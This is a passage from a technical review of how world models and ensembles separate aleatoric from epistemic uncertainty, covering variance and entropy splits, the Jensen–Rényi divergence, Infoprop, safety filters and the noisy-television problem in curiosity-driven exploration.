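The boundary between parameters and hidden states also depends on how the problem is formulated. Research on Bayes-adaptive decision problems, in which an agent learns the rules while acting, relies on this. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) notes that the uncertainty in these problems usually comes from an unknown transition function, whereas in ordinary partially observed problems it comes from an unobserved state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) converts the first kind of uncertainty into the second by adding the history of states and actions to the state.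 For agents that face both problems at once, *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) similarly represents what the agent has learned about the rules as a vector of counts and includes that vector in the hidden state.

Whether a test push can reduce uncertainty about friction depends on the training data. If the recordings come from hundreds of floors, an RSSM can learn that floors differ and use its memory to infer which kind it is on. Friction is then a hidden state, which a test push can reveal. If all the recordings come from one floor, the weights encode that floor's friction as a constant. The network has not learned to connect a long slide with a slippery floor, so a test push does not help, and only different training data would.

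### What the spread in EpicWorldModel measures

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of a single model's predictions to guide exploration. It starts from a type of world model that predicts a single latent, a compressed representation of the next frames. In the paper's example, a robot has to find a fridge outside its field of view. If the fridge was usually on the right in the training data, the model predicts it on the right, even in a kitchen where it is on the left. The paper replaces this predictor with a stochastic one that turns Gaussian noise into a possible future latent, so different noise samples give different futures.

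For each candidate action sequence, the planner draws several noise vectors and computes one future from each. The signal $\mathcal{U}$ is the variance across these futures, averaged over the latent's $d$ coordinates. The planner then minimises the average distance to the goal minus $\beta\,\mathcal{U}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours uncertain outcomes. Feng and colleagues treat the samples as an ensemble and call $\mathcal{U}$ disagreement, but all the samples come from the same learned weights and differ only in their random noise.

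Their Proposition 1 concerns the stability of training. Proposition 2 says what the spread measures. For a well-trained predictor,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance of the future latent, given the recent frames and the planned actions. The proof takes "well-trained" to mean that the samples come from the correct distribution. That assumption removes the parameter term altogether, so $\mathcal{U}$ estimates the variance from the hidden state and the variance from noise, added together. If one latent coordinate is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, lifting a cup and tossing a coin both contribute a variance of 1, and the planner gets the same bonus for each.

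A remark after the proposition connects $\mathcal{U}$ to expected information gain, a standard measure of how much an observation would teach an agent. Feng and colleagues interpret each noise vector $\varepsilon$ as a "seed" of the world and compute the information that the future latent $z'$ would provide about it. With $x$ for the recent frames and $a$ for the actions,

$$I(\varepsilon; z' \mid x,a) \;=\; H[z' \mid x,a] - H[z' \mid x,a,\varepsilon].$$

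Once the noise is fixed, the predictor is deterministic, so they drop the subtracted term and are left with the total entropy. (This works for latents rounded to a finite grid. For continuous ones, the dropped term would be minus infinity.) By this measure, a coin toss is worth a full bit of information. But the bit is about a random number that the planner drew for itself, and the next prediction uses a fresh one. An explorer who wants to learn about the kitchen needs

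$$I(s; z' \mid x,a) \;=\; H[z' \mid x,a] - H[z' \mid x,a,s],$$

which subtracts whatever would still be uncertain if the present state $s$ were known. It is one bit for lifting the cup and zero for tossing the coin.

The two formulas nearly agree when the world is static and the only uncertainty is about what is out of view. In a simulated kitchen, for example, the fridge has a fixed location that the robot can find by looking around. Feng and colleagues tested such a task and grouped the episodes by how much of the fridge the robot could see at the start. Where less than half was visible, the exploration bonus raised successes from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. Where at least 95% was visible, it lowered them from 21 in 22 to 19 in 22. The groups are small, and Feng and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but the pattern fits the formulas, since the bonus helped only when the spread was mostly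 about the location of the goal.

A larger comparison in a simulated maze supports the same conclusion. Switching the bonus on raised the success rate from 76.5% to 83.5%, with one training run per setting. The deterministic baseline reached 74.0% even with 20 times its usual search budget. All of these tasks involve partly hidden surroundings. Feng and colleagues report no test with a source of endless randomness in view, such as a screen of static, where $\mathcal{U}$ would stay high however long the robot looked.

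Even uncertainty about the fridge's location is reducible only if the model can retain that location. In the kitchen test, the predictor received three frames taken five steps apart. Once the fridge is no longer in those frames, its position may become uncertain again, unless the surroundings reveal it. An RSSM could keep the position in memory for longer, so the same look around would reduce the uncertainty for more of the episode.

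### Which premises the critics dispute

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the person modelling it. In their account, written for engineering reliability, an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. They keep the distinction because it shows which uncertainties could be reduced with more work. They also warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and that a modeller who mislabels it may overlook this dependence.

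The dependence can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose one floor in ten is too slippery to brake on, and a robot has to brake ten times on the same floor. The robot has a 10% chance of failing at least once and the same chance of failing every time. A model that treats the grip as fresh noise at each stop puts these chances at 65% and one in ten billion. An RSSM can make this mistake if it redraws the grip from its prior at every imagined step instead of drawing it once and keeping it in memory.

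ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* adapts an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to a chatbot that can ask its user questions. The uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but becomes reducible if the chatbot may ask another question, even though nothing about the user has changed. Whether uncertainty about the cup is reducible likewise depends on whether the robot is allowed to touch it.

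The post also describes a dispute about how to classify the error of models that are too simple. A linear model fitted to a curved relationship will have some error even with infinite data. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model in the chosen class count this error as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because a richer class of models would remove it. A network too small to learn the rule behind the screen would have the same kind of error.

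Hüllermeier and Waegeman think the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is sound once all four parts of the setting are fixed, but they dispute that either kind is absolute. They admit that the distinction requires assumptions nobody can fully check, normally that the learner's class of models contains a good one and that the data source stays the same. If someone may swap the coin for a biased one between tosses, even the estimate of the next toss's uncertainty becomes unreliable.

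*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and argues that two concepts are too few. Researchers use "aleatoric", for example, for the randomness in the training data, for the randomness in the test data, and for the uncertainty a model would retain after infinite training. These need not be equal. The paper proposes to start from a decision instead. Let $L[p]$ be the average loss that the best available action would incur if the prediction $p$ were correct. For a squared-error loss, $L$ is the variance, and for a logarithmic loss it is the entropy. If a plan $\pi$ for collecting data yields $m$ new observations and updates the prediction from $p_n$ to $p_{n+m}$, the expected reduction in uncertainty is

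$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m) = L[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L[p_{n+m}]\big].$$

Suppose the robot must name the side of the coin under the cup and loses one point if it is wrong. Its expected loss is half a point. Lifting the cup reduces that to zero, but a million recordings of other tosses don't reduce it at all. If the robot only has to drive past the table, the coin doesn't affect its loss, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. Car A's random steering in open space doesn't affect the loss either, if the loss counts only collisions.

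Strictly, the reducible part is the limit of this quantity as $m$ goes to infinity. The paper recommends using a finite $m$ to estimate it, since no one has infinite data. The estimate still requires the model to simulate the observations it might receive, and those simulations can be wrong.

Young criticizes the common practice of defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove, while measuring it by the mutual information between the unknown rule and the outcome. The definition and the measure conflict in the example with two locations, where the whole bit counts as epistemic under the measure but not under the definition. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data would reduce. In practice, the boundary between them is gradual. If one recorded step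 in 10,000 came from car B's strip, a sample of 5,000 independently drawn steps would still have a 61% chance of containing none from that strip.

A National Academies Press review of guidance on earthquake risk objects that the size of the epistemic part of the uncertainty depends on which models the analysts happened to select. It also questions whether the people who use the results need epistemic uncertainty separated from randomness.

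Separating randomness from ignorance matters to a robot's designer if it leads to different actions. Once the designer has fixed the sensors, the memory, the network and the practical ways of collecting data, they can ask what would improve each uncertain prediction. If it would take recordings from a new place, the prediction has no data behind it, and a safety filter can reasonably be set to treat it as unreliable. If a look or a test push would resolve the uncertainty, the robot can slow down and check first. If nothing available would improve the prediction, as with a coin toss, the robot can only plan for both outcomes and avoid actions that either outcome would make dangerous.

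## Splitting predictive uncertainty with an ensemble

When the sensors, memory and network are fixed, a designer can estimate how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from missing data by comparing how wide the ensemble members' distributions are with how far apart those distributions are. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derived the two standard ways to do this, one based on variance and one on entropy. The paper used a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. An ensemble of $K$ networks approximates that distribution with $K$ equally likely sets of weights.

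### The variance split

Suppose member $k$ predicts an outcome $y$ with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. To sample from the ensemble's averaged prediction, pick a member at random and draw from its distribution. Over many such draws, $y^2$ averages to the mean of $\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2$. Subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2.$$

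The left-hand term, the mean of the members' variances, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The right-hand term, the variance of their means, estimates epistemic uncertainty. Here are two predictions from an ensemble of five.

| | Familiar noise | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | all 0 | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Each member's variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the variances | 1 | 0.01 |
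| Variance of the means | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.51 |

A safety filter with a threshold of 0.8 on the total variance would flag the familiar noise and miss the unfamiliar state. Any threshold low enough to catch the unfamiliar state would also flag the noise. A threshold of 0.1 on the variance of the means flags only the unfamiliar state.

### The entropy split

Write $p_k$ for member $k$'s distribution and $\bar p$ for the average of all $K$. The entropy of $\bar p$ is the average, over members, of $-\int p_k \log \bar p$, and each of these integrals equals the member's own entropy plus its KL divergence from $\bar p$. Therefore

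$$H[\bar p] \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H[p_k] \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The average member entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The average divergence is the mutual information between the outcome and the member that produced it, which measures how much an outcome would reveal about its member. With the familiar noise, all five members are identical and the mutual information is zero. In the unfamiliar state, their distributions hardly overlap, so an outcome nearly always identifies its member and the mutual information is 1.58 nats, close to the maximum of $\log 5 = 1.61$. The total entropy is as misleading as the total variance, since it is higher for the noise (1.42 nats) than for the unfamiliar state (0.70 nats).

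*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that both splits are cases of one generalised law of total variance. It also warns that the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, as it is for each member in the unfamiliar state (−0.88 nats). *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) adds that this entropy depends on the choice of variables. Switching from metres to millimetres adds $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats to both the total and the average member entropy. The mutual information is the difference between them, so it stays the same, but the variance of the means grows a millionfold. This is a good reason to prefer the mutual information in a learned latent space, where the coordinates have no natural units.

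Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split by having a model select its own training points, either where mutual information was highest or where total entropy was highest. After 150 rounds, they measured the average log-probability that the model assigned to test data (higher is better). On a curve whose noise varied from place to place, the model scored −1.79 when selecting by mutual information and −1.92 when selecting by total entropy. On "wet-chicken", a simulated system with complicated random transitions, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57, respectively. On a curve with two possible branches, they were almost equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because both measures happened to rise where data were scarce.

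In wet-chicken, the mutual information was highest near an edge where the dynamics throw the agent back across the arena, even though another corner had fewer recordings. The transitions near that edge were harder to learn and needed more data.

### The Jensen–Rényi divergence

The entropy of an average of several Gaussians has no exact formula, and sampling estimates are slow in a large latent space. For their safety filter, Seo and colleagues therefore replace the usual entropy with the Rényi entropy of order 2, $H_2[p] = -\log \int p(y)^2\,dy$. The Jensen–Rényi divergence (JRD) is the $H_2$ of the averaged prediction minus the average $H_2$ of the members. Squaring an average of Gaussians leaves only products of two Gaussians, whose integrals are known exactly. With means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_i$, the result is

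$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\log\Big[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log D_{ii}, \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\big)}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j|}}.$$

For two members with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in one dimension, and means that differ by $\Delta$, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{JRD} = \log 2 - \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\big).$$

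If the means differ by 1, their variance is 0.25, but the JRD is about 0.12 when each member's predicted variance is 1 and about 0.69 ($\log 2$) when it is 0.01. When the members differ only slightly, the JRD is roughly the variance of their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the same disagreement produces a smaller JRD when the predicted noise is larger.

This discount is useful because networks take longer to agree on noisy data, and dividing by the noise partly corrects for that. But it also means the measure doesn't reflect the physical size of a disagreement. Two members that place a gripper 2 millimetres apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, have a JRD of 0.38, while two that place it a metre apart, each with a standard deviation of a metre, have a JRD of only 0.12. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) instead derives measures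 from the continuous ranked probability score, which has the same units as the outcome. The corresponding divergence is about 1 millimetre for the close pair and 27 centimetres for the distant one.

The JRD also has a ceiling of $\log K$, which $K$ equally wide members reach when their distributions no longer overlap. Seo and colleagues use ten members for the simulated car and five for the robot arms, so their ceilings are 2.30 and 1.61. The unfamiliar state in the table already has a JRD of 1.61, and moving its five means ten times further apart would barely raise it.

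Small differences also add up across coordinates. If two members' means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in one coordinate, the JRD is about 0.001. If they differ by that much in each of 500 coordinates, the JRD is 0.44, almost two thirds of the ceiling.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists the average KL divergence between pairs of members as an alternative with no upper bound. For the two members whose means differ by 1, this divergence is 0.5 at a variance of 1 and 50 at a variance of 0.01. The survey notes that the measure becomes unstable when a member assigns almost no probability to an outcome.

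Unlike mutual information, the order-2 JRD can be negative. If two members predict the same mean with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the JRD is −0.09. A filter using it could therefore miss places where the members disagree only about the amount of noise.

### What the members have to get right

Disagreement between ensemble members represents ignorance only if the members differ in the ways the missing data would allow. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) distinguishes data uncertainty, which is the variation caused by training on a different sample of recordings, from procedural uncertainty, which comes from random starting weights and the order of training. It argues that many methods capture only procedural uncertainty.

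For example, suppose the data contain four flips of car A's steering at some spot, three to the left and one to the right. Networks that fit these flips closely will all predict a 75% chance of a left turn, even if they start from different weights. Yet four tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least this uneven more often than not. Bootstrapping recovers some of the missing variation between networks by training each one on a random resample of the recordings. With left coded as −1 and right as +1, the average of the four flips is −0.5, and the averages of the resamples have a variance of 0.19 around it.

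*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) partly defends ordinary ensembles. It proves that a bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty becomes correct as the amount of data goes to infinity. It also shows that ensembles with random starting weights capture the part of that uncertainty due to randomness in training, which was the majority in the paper's experiments. These results are reassuring for ensembles on average, but they don't rule out a spot like the one with four flips.

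The loss function that Singh analysed drives every predicted variance to zero, and the JRD then reaches its maximum if the means differ even slightly. The standard Gaussian likelihood has a milder fault. According to the 2026 survey, it divides the gradient at each data point by the predicted variance, so training neglects regions that the network fits badly. The network may predict high noise in a difficult region and then largely stop learning about it. Weighted versions of the loss correct this.

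A model can fit its data well and still split its uncertainty incorrectly. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) examined the kind of model that Depeweg and colleagues used, where random inputs and uncertain weights can explain the same variation. When trained with one common approximate method, the model reconstructed its training data well, but its uncertainty split was inaccurate when judged against a more exact reference method.

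Given plenty of data on car A, every Gaussian member predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, just as with the familiar noise in the table. The disagreement is correctly zero, because the members have nothing left to learn about the odds, but the predicted distribution has the wrong shape. If the real turns form two narrow peaks, at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 95% of them fall within 0.2 of a peak. The Gaussian gives those two regions a combined probability of only 19%. Its entropy is also too high, at 1.42 nats instead of −0.19.

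If every ensemble member predicts a Gaussian, disagreement between them cannot reveal a non-Gaussian shape. Their predictions for car A would be the same if its steering noise were Gaussian. In Depeweg and colleagues' tests, a Gaussian process that assumed Gaussian noise scored −2.86 on the two-branch curve, compared with −2.04 for their more flexible model. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian assumption may fail when the dynamics have several distinct outcomes. In their robot-arm experiments, the ensemble fits Gaussians to latents that include 32 categorical variables, so the mismatch exists even when the physics is simple.

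*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes measures based on the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability. For two narrow peaks, that region would be two short intervals instead of one long one. Each ensemble member would still need to predict a distribution that can have two peaks.

**Shared bias.** If every member makes the same error, the variance split counts that error as noise. Let $f(x)$ be the true mean outcome for input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ the mean that all members predict, and $\sigma^2(x)$ the true noise. The variance that best fits the data is then

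$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

With a true noise of 0.01 and a shared error of 0.7, the members would all predict a variance of 0.5. The total is almost the same as for the unfamiliar state, but the variance of the means is zero. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect on synthetic data. Their curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, their ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and greatly overestimated the noise, while its members' predictions differed little. They conclude that no method of this kind can fully represent epistemic uncertainty, because measuring the bias would require the true distribution.

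*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that such models can still be trusted locally if they are "epistemically calibrated". The two papers define bias differently. Jiménez and colleagues compare the prediction with the truth at each input, while the reply averages over inputs that receive the same prediction. The reply also proves that a calibrated model cannot encode bias in its spread, which concedes much of Jiménez and colleagues' point. For a robot, calibration has to be checked on recorded data, so it offers little assurance about ground the recordings never covered.

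### Conflict is not the same as ignorance

Mutual information may be the wrong measure of ignorance even with a perfect ensemble. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that such a measure should have and shows that mutual information violates several. In its main example, a learner is unsure of the probability $\theta$ of one of two possible outcomes, such as a left or a right turn.

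If the learner considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally plausible, a common way to represent complete ignorance, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Under the split, 0.72 bits of this are aleatoric and 0.28 are epistemic. If the learner instead knows that $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, the whole bit is epistemic. The second learner knows more because it has ruled out every value in between, yet its epistemic score is more than three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

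Car B's ensemble can produce either pattern in the unrecorded strip. The mutual information is 1 bit if the networks confidently make opposite predictions, and 0.28 bits if their probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of half a bit, the filter would stop the car only in the first case, although neither ensemble has any data about the strip.

The score also depends on where the plausible values lie. A uniform distribution over $\theta$ from 0.3 to 0.7 scores 0.04 bits, while one from 0 to 0.4 scores 0.07 bits, even though the intervals are equally long and so seem to reflect equal ignorance about $\theta$.

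*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) addresses this part of the criticism by measuring uncertainty with variances, since the variance of $\theta$ is 0.013 for both intervals. But the variance-based measure is still higher for conflict than for ignorance. It is 0.25 when $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, and 0.083 when $\theta$ is completely unknown.

Another defence of mutual information is that it was meant for a different purpose. Depeweg and colleagues derive it as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights after one more observation. By that standard the scores are sensible, because the second learner would learn from one observation whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, while the completely ignorant one would learn much less. Mutual information is therefore well suited to choosing the next data point. A safety filter, however, must check whether any data support the prediction,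 and a low value does not show whether they do.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. With two outcomes, the total cannot exceed 1 bit. Before any data arrive, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum, so the aleatoric part would have to be zero even if the outcome is a fair coin toss. In practice, the aleatoric term is an average over the members' predictions, so a lack of data distorts it too.

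Their experiments show this distortion. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets, using ensembles of ten networks and a single-network approximation that needs less compute. More data should leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged or raise it towards its true value. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the estimate instead started high and fell. When the classifiers saw kinds of shapes absent from training, the ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose, while the single-network method's rise was almost entirely epistemic. An ensemble-based filter that ignores the aleatoric estimate would therefore discard some of the evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

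### How separate the two estimates are in practice

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the entropy split on a larger scale. They applied it to twelve methods, including ensembles and dropout, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They computed the rank correlation between the split's two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

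Even correct estimates would be somewhat correlated, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so should have higher epistemic uncertainty. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic scores with the disagreement among human labellers. They found a correlation of at most 0.45, so the correlation beyond that seems to come from the methods.

A pair of unrelated methods did much better. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Its score had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. It was also the best detector of corrupted images in the benchmark, but this result overstates its ability. Its designers' procedure tunes it on corrupted images, and its advantage disappeared at a higher level of corruption.

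All of these tests used classifiers. QUEST notes that researchers have studied measures for continuous outcomes much less, and a world model's next latent is often continuous, so we can't assume the high correlations hold for world models. They do show that an exact formula for the split doesn't guarantee two separate signals. A designer can repeat the test on a world model by ranking recorded transitions by each estimate and comparing the two rankings.

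### PETSUS

Researchers used the split to plan with models of measured states, such as positions and joint angles, before applying it to learned latents. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023), a later version of a 2021 conference paper, describes an early example called PETSUS. PETSUS extends a popular planning method in which an ensemble of Gaussian networks simulates many possible futures, switching randomly between members at each step. That method averages the cost over all futures, which mixes the members' disagreement with the noise.

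PETSUS computes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Its aleatoric estimate is the average variance (or entropy) that the members predict along the simulated futures. For the epistemic estimate, it follows a path of mean predictions and adds the variance of the members' means to the variance of their predicted variances. The second term detects disagreement about the noise level, which the first term misses and which can make the JRD negative. However, the two terms have different units. Switching from metres to millimetres multiplies the first by a million and the second by a trillion, so their relative weight depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

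The planner penalises aleatoric uncertainty and rewards epistemic uncertainty because it is meant to explore. A safety filter would need to penalise epistemic uncertainty instead. The planner also incurs a separate penalty whenever the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a limit, whichever kind of uncertainty is responsible. One test environment has three bridges over lava: the shortest is exposed to random gusts of wind, the longest has walls, and the third has neither wind nor walls. A planner that avoided all uncertainty might never practise on the third bridge, while one that sought out all uncertainty would favour the windy one. Vlastelica and colleagues report that separating the two kinds of uncertainty was essential for good performance in such environments.

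### Infoprop

Infoprop goes further and removes the members' disagreement from the simulated futures. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) observe that switching randomly between members treats their disagreement as extra noise, which accumulates over a rollout. One step of Infoprop works as follows for a single coordinate.

1. It fuses the members into one Gaussian. The fused variance $\bar\Sigma$ is the harmonic mean of the members' variances, and the fused mean $\bar\mu$ gives more weight to members with smaller variances.
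2. It computes the epistemic variance $\Sigma^\Delta$, the average squared distance of the members' means from $\bar\mu$.
3. It draws a sample $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen member and moves it towards the fused mean, to $\bar\mu + G(\hat s - \bar\mu)$, where $G = \bar\Sigma/(\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta)$.
4. It adds fresh noise with variance $(1-G)\,\bar\Sigma$, which brings the overall variance back to $\bar\Sigma$.

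The entropy of the fresh noise measures how much information the model's errors have destroyed. Infoprop stops a rollout when this entropy is too high at a single step or its sum over the rollout is too large. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of the entropy values on the training data.

For the familiar noise in the table, $G$ is 1 and the sample stays where it is. In the unfamiliar state, $\bar\Sigma = 0.01$ and $\Sigma^\Delta = 0.5$, so $G$ is about 0.02 and almost every sample ends up near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This replaces five conflicting predictions with one confident prediction in the middle. Detecting the unfamiliar state then depends on the stopping rule, which can fail because the variance of the fresh noise, $\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma^\Delta/(\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta)$, is never larger than $\bar\Sigma$. That variance is 0.0098 in the unfamiliar state, but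 0.0196 in a familiar, noisy state with $\bar\Sigma = 1$ and a slight remaining disagreement of $\Sigma^\Delta = 0.02$. If such noisy states are common in the training data, the limit will lie above the unfamiliar state's value and the rollout will continue.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) allows other measures for the single-step check, including the members' average KL divergence from the averaged prediction. This is the mutual information, and it correctly ranks the unfamiliar state (1.58 nats) above the noisy one (about 0.01 nats).

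Infoprop also assumes that, wherever it uses the model, the members do not underestimate the noise and share negligible bias. It works well when these assumptions hold. On a simulated random walk, its rollouts matched the true spread closely, while random switching greatly overstated it. On standard simulated robots, Frauenknecht and colleagues extended rollouts to up to 100 steps, compared with about 10 for two earlier methods, and matched or exceeded the better of the two on several tasks. Training was unstable on the most complex robot, a humanoid, which they attribute mainly to how the controller learns from the simulated data. Standard simulated robots have little or no randomness, so these results mostly show that Infoprop limits model error, while the random walk tests more directly whether it separates error from noise.

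In later work using the method, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly beat a conventional controller. They also describe Dyna-SAuR, a safety filter that uses Infoprop rollouts to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. It had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the expected number. All of these systems predict measured states, whose meaning stays fixed as the model learns. A latent world model must also learn its coordinates from images, and ensemble members may agree on the next latent even when their shared encoder has left out an important detail.

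## Noisy environments in which disagreement stays high

Ensemble methods rest on the assumption that members come to agree wherever data are plentiful, even when outcomes are noisy. Most tests of this assumption come from research on exploration, where an agent earns a reward for reaching states that its model does not yet predict well. Once the noise is familiar, the agent should stop seeking it out, just as a safety filter should stop blocking it.

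### The noisy television problem

In the noisy television problem, a novelty signal stays high on a source of endless randomness. Schmidhuber (1991) described the problem in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, before it had that name. An earlier version of his system rewarded the controller whenever the world model's prediction was wrong. This works well in a predictable environment, because the model improves in the situations that the controller seeks out, the reward there falls, and the controller moves on. In a random environment, the model keeps making errors however long it trains, so the controller keeps receiving rewards where there is nothing left to learn.

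Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the problem with an actual (simulated) television. Their agents received a curiosity reward of

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

where $x$ is the camera image and $\phi$ is a network that turns it into a list of features. Even with a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent does best by finding the most random transitions available. In practice they used the squared prediction error, which has the same weakness.

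Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a 3D maze with nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal, where it scored a point only for reaching the goal. The agent never got there without a curiosity reward, but with one it typically learned to get there every time. When they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The effect had not appeared in their experiments on games, so they built this maze to demonstrate it. They also pointed out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a hidden state can have the same effect as true randomness.

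Agents that use raw prediction error still have this problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested one on a grid where half the cells were random. The agent's world model error levelled off between 5.5 and 5.9, while one that moved at random got the error down to about 2.3.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish noise that is present whatever the agent does, such as a wall of flickering pixels, from noise that an action triggers, such as a new television picture when the agent presses a button on the remote control. Some curiosity methods can ignore the flickering wall because they train the feature network to identify the agent's action from the images before and after it, and the flicker doesn't help with that. But a new picture on the television is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the features may well retain it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021),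 in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, say that the television with a remote control exposed this weakness. A robot has to deal with both kinds of noise, since its camera noise is always present and its wheels may spin only when it accelerates hard.

### Why disagreement should fall to zero

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, proposed rewarding the variance of an ensemble's predictions instead of their error. A standard decomposition, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues use to analyse curiosity, explains why this should help. Let $s'$ be the next state, $m$ its true mean, and $\hat s$ the prediction of a model trained on a random sample of data. Then

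$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s'-\hat s)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s'-m)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat s]-m\big)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s-\mathbb{E}[\hat s])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

An agent rewarded for prediction error can observe only the sum of the variance and noise terms. Ensemble disagreement estimates the variance term alone, and can do so before the outcome arrives. Networks trained to minimise squared error all approach the mean $m$ as their data accumulate, so the variance term shrinks to zero while the noise term does not change.

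Pathak and colleagues tested the disagreement among five networks in three noisy settings. In the first, which used the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, an image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough samples, disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. In a copy of the maze from Burda and colleagues, disagreement and prediction error worked about equally well without the noisy television, and disagreement worked better with it. Disagreement also did better than earlier methods on Atari games that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An ensemble was a better source of disagreement than dropout.

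The digit test is the clearest evidence because it measures disagreement directly. In the maze and the games, a good score shows that the noise did not trap the agent, but disagreement at the television may still have been well above zero. The networks in those two tests also had an easier task than they would in a world model, because they predicted the features of a fixed random network.

### Plan2Explore

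*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to the RSSM. Its agent, Plan2Explore, trains five small networks alongside the world model. Each network predicts the embedding of the next image from the current latent state and an action. This embedding is the image encoder's output before the RSSM uses it to compute the posterior. The reward is the variance of the five predictions. Because this reward doesn't require the next image, the agent can calculate it along latent rollouts and plan a route to unfamiliar states, rather than discovering that they are unfamiliar only after reaching them.

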